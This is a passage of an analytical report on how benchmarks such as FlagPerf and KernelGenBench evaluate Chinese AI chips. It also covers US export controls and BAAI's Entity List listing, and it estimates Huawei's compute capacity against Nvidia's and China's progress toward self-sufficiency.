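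These rankings are useful to a company that buys tokens, but they don't show which chip is best. A provider can shorten its delays by spreading requests over more chips, or by storing the results of processing text that users send repeatedly. Its customers usually don't know whether Nvidia or Chinese hardware handles their requests. AIPerf has therefore moved away from comparing chips, which is FlagPerf's purpose, though its testing method has become more careful.

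### How far the results can guide a buyer

The table compares the published accounts of these tests. "Scores by chip" means measured speeds that a reader could use to rank named products.

| Test | What it evaluates | Foreign hardware | Scores by chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlagPerf, Huawei's test | One maker's hardware | None named | No |
| xpu-perf | Chips and compilers | Intel, Habana, Graphcore | No, specifications only |
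| DeepLink | Correctness of operators | Nvidia, as the reference | No, compatibility only |
| Ten-chip test | Chips serving AI models | None | No |
| Tiangai 300 demonstration | Two chips | Nvidia H200 | Reported parity in chosen scenarios |
| AISHPerf 3.0 | Software agents | One of six chips | No |
| AIPerf 2026 | Cloud services | Providers' chips not named | No |

The evidence is strongest on compatibility. Huawei and MetaX chips appear in DeepLink's table, in AISHPerf's fault cases and among the chips that FlagOS developers adapted to a new Alibaba model in August 2026. Different organisations did this work for different purposes, so it is hard to dismiss as one company's publicity. Chip makers' own announcements add less. Lin told 高 that many makers now wait for the FlagOS community to adapt a new model and then announce support for it themselves. Counting both the community's report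 and the maker's announcement would then count the same work twice.

Buyers have little evidence of how fast these chips are compared with Nvidia's, beyond Iluvatar's demonstration. The missing scores are weak evidence that none has clearly beaten a current Nvidia chip in a neutral test, because a maker would probably publicize such a result. But makers may have agreed to a joint test only on condition that nobody published a ranking, and some may not want to draw US regulators' attention to a chip's exact performance.

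A published score may overstate or understate the speed a particular buyer gets. A vendor's engineers know their chip and can spend weeks tuning one model, so a customer without their help may get less speed on the first day. A year later the same customer may get more, as with the 910B's gains on GLM-5.3-Flash. To compare scores from different dates fairly, a tester would therefore have to rerun both chips with current software.

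## What the evidence says about China's compute self-sufficiency

A country is self-sufficient in AI computing if it can meet its needs with chips and software it can make or maintain itself. FlagPerf and similar tests measure how well particular chips work. Self-sufficiency also depends on how many of these chips China can produce and whether it can make them without foreign parts.

### What the United States restricts

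The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips.

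Nvidia's H200 is a partial exception. In January 2026, the US began reviewing applications to export it to China case by case (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived at first. US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler called the number delivered by July very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

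By then, the Chinese government was also holding back imports to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but Chinese buyers could not count on getting it.

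Two days later, a new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This US measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its calculations, and about 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

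### BAAI on the Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to its Entity List effective 25 March 2025. According to the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), anyone supplying BAAI with an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the bureau will normally refuse. The requirement also covers certain foreign-made products, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

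The US government added BAAI to its Entity List, accusing it of seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation and of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The notice does not name the models or chips. BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). BIS had listed Zhipu, the model developer that takes part in FlagPerf, two months earlier (Federal Register, 2025).

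The listing restricts what others may supply to BAAI, which makes it difficult for BAAI to buy current Nvidia chips for comparison. FlagPerf therefore depends more heavily on partners that already own them. The listing does not by itself stop anyone from using code that BAAI has already published.

### Four parts of self-sufficiency

A country's usable computing power depends on the number of chips, the speed of each, the links between them and the software. Huawei is China's largest AI chip developer, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has compared it with Nvidia on all four.

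| Part | Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 | What FlagPerf measures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 1.5 million and 5.9 million produced | Nothing |
| Speed per chip | Peak of 2,000 TFLOPS for the Ascend 950 and 13,500 for the B300, at 4-bit precision | Speed on real models |
| Links between chips | 384 and 72 chips in one fast network | Speed on one or several servers |
| Software | Huawei's CANN is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA | Its effect on speed, combined with the chip's |

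Epoch AI measures computing power by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 units and Nvidia's at 23 million, which puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the figure is no higher than 6%.

The links between chips are Huawei's strongest point. It makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, and it plans systems with 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei's larger system is layered, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Data travelling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested. A FlagPerf run on two servers with eight chips each would fit inside a single rack, so it would not test the slower connections between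 racks and pods.

### Chinese chips in use

In March 2026, BAAI announced that chips from six Chinese makers had completed training from start to finish under FlagOS. The makers were Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Kunlunxin. According to *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (纯钧, 2026), the work covered three types of model and five clusters of about a thousand chips, some of which mixed different chips. The Hygon cluster trained a multimodal model with 32 billion parameters, and the Moore Threads cluster trained a model for robots.

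BAAI said that the training results for a specified language model closely matched those on leading international hardware. This is good evidence that the software works on more than a few servers, but BAAI gave no speeds. If each of 1,000 chips sustained 100 trillion operations per second, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 22 days. At a quarter of that speed, it would take about three months. Both runs could produce equally good models, but a buyer would pay four times as much for chip time in the slower one.

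The FlagOS community also adapted GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model with 753 billion parameters, to chips from Moore Threads, T-Head, MetaX and Hygon. In a comparison FlagOS published, the model scored 84.34% on MetaX's chip and 85.85% on Nvidia's on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The gap is three questions, which could easily be chance. The MetaX version needs four servers, and FlagOS did not report its speed.

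DeepSeek has published much more detailed numbers. On 1 December 2026, the company released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and said the chips were already handling large volumes of user traffic. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the figures come from two hours of operation that day. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

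The wait is short largely because DeepSeek reuses stored results. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), it could reuse earlier processing for 97.2% of the input, so an average request contained about 2,800 new tokens. Each chip processed 26,030 new tokens per second at full load. At that rate, one chip would need almost four seconds to read a new 98,000-token text. The often-quoted throughput of 929,600 tokens per second includes the stored tokens.

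DeepSeek also reported revenue of about 118 yuan per chip per hour at its off-peak prices, before costs. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) quotes the company describing its system's speed and economy as among the best in the world. The announcement did not give the number of chips, their share of DeepSeek's traffic or the same measurements on Nvidia hardware. The results are still stronger evidence than a benchmark run, because the workload came from paying customers and other companies can now try the code.

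Training is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's when it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand to help. The food-delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, fifty times as many as in one of BAAI's clusters. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

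### Generating operators for different chips

Each of these projects needed operators written for a particular chip. For the 2026 paper on *KernelGenBench*, FlagOS researchers, including Lin Yonghua, gave language models and coding agents 110 PyTorch operators to write for each of six chips. They allowed 30 minutes per operator. The agents wrote in Triton, a programming language that compilers can translate for different chips. An operator counted as correct only if it passed every test case.

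The table gives the percentage of correct operators for three of the nine combinations of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Nvidia A100 | Moore Threads | Hygon | Iluvatar CoreX | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 92 | 93 | 88 | 83 | 89 | 96 |
| AutoKernel, GLM-5.0 | 87 | 56 | 64 | 25 | 53 | 59 |
| AutoKernel, MiniMax M-2.5 | 66 | 71 | 66 | 50 | 61 | 71 |

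A strong agent can evidently write correct code for most of these operators on any of the chips. The fall from 87% to 25% is partly due to one pairing of agent and model, since the same agent did better on Iluvatar's chip with another model. The chip's software also contributed to the fall, because its compiler sometimes hung or crashed and at least 10 of the 110 operators needed features or data types that it did not support.

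Correct code can still be slow. On Platform A, the operators Claude Code wrote ran at 18% of the speed of the chip's own versions, compared with 86% on Nvidia. Claude Code also used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and up to twice as much time on the other chips as on Nvidia's. Most of these results come from a single run, and newer models would probably do better.

The best results also depended on an American model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. When the researchers ran three Chinese models in Claude Code instead, 23% to 69% of the operators for Iluvatar's chip were correct. Developers can keep using an operator once it exists, so relying on a foreign model is a smaller dependence than needing foreign chips, but new models keep requiring new operators.

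Because commercial agreements keep Platforms A and B anonymous, a buyer cannot find out which chip ran the generated code so slowly. These agreements are direct evidence that some makers let BAAI's researchers publish results only if their platforms are not named, and FlagPerf's maintainers may face similar demands.

### How many chips China can supply

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the size and number of its cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the servers could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the racks. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

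Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the upper end would be only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

One site is a poor measure of a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. But their national figures support the same conclusion. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Together, they would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

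Many of these chips also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled such memory before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Benchmark scores cannot show this reliance, so a 910C with Korean memory may score well on FlagPerf even though Huawei cannot keep making it.

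### Better software or more chips

Better software can, within months, get more out of chips that China already has. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change speed more than tenfold on the same hardware. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which export controls push Chinese laboratories onto Ascend chips, their engineers find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes the faults and designs its next chips accordingly. Liu Dingding, quoted in the state-run Global Times (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*), argues that because DeepSeek has shared its code, other teams can now start from its working solutions instead of adapting software made for Nvidia.

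Common tests could speed this up by directing engineers to the slowest part of a system. They could also give buyers the confidence to try smaller makers' chips, which would add to the usable supply if those chips would otherwise sit idle. Tests on real models can also correct an overly pessimistic view of Chinese hardware. The B300's peak speed is almost seven times that of the Ascend 950DT, but it reads memory only twice as fast, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip generates text. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs half as much, in which case the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

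The argument that production is the real limit rests on the size of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If better software doubled the useful work from every chip Huawei makes in 2026, and Nvidia's software did not improve, Huawei's output would rise from about 4% of Nvidia's to about 8%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

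The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia leads by a factor of about 26 in 2026, but closer to its figure for chips with Chinese-made HBM only, where the gap is almost 200-fold.

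The production argument is stronger for total computing power. Software can multiply the useful work each chip does, but further gains get harder as a chip approaches its peak speed, and Nvidia's software is improving too. However, Nvidia supplies the whole world, so a Chinese company that produces a small fraction of Nvidia's output could still meet a larger fraction of China's needs, and other Chinese companies also make chips. DeepSeek's service suggests that Chinese hardware can already meet part of the demand for running models, but the largest training runs need far more chips in one place.

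### FlagPerf's influence on purchases and policy

None of these accounts of chip use and trade policy links a purchase or a government decision to a FlagPerf result. DeepSeek supported its claims with measurements from its own service, and BAAI did not mention FlagPerf in its announcement about the six chip makers.

Governments have had a more visible effect than FlagPerf on what Chinese companies buy. Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports of the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. On paper, those H200s have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A better FlagPerf score for a Chinese chip would hardly have changed Beijing's decision, though it could still help a company choose between two Chinese chips.
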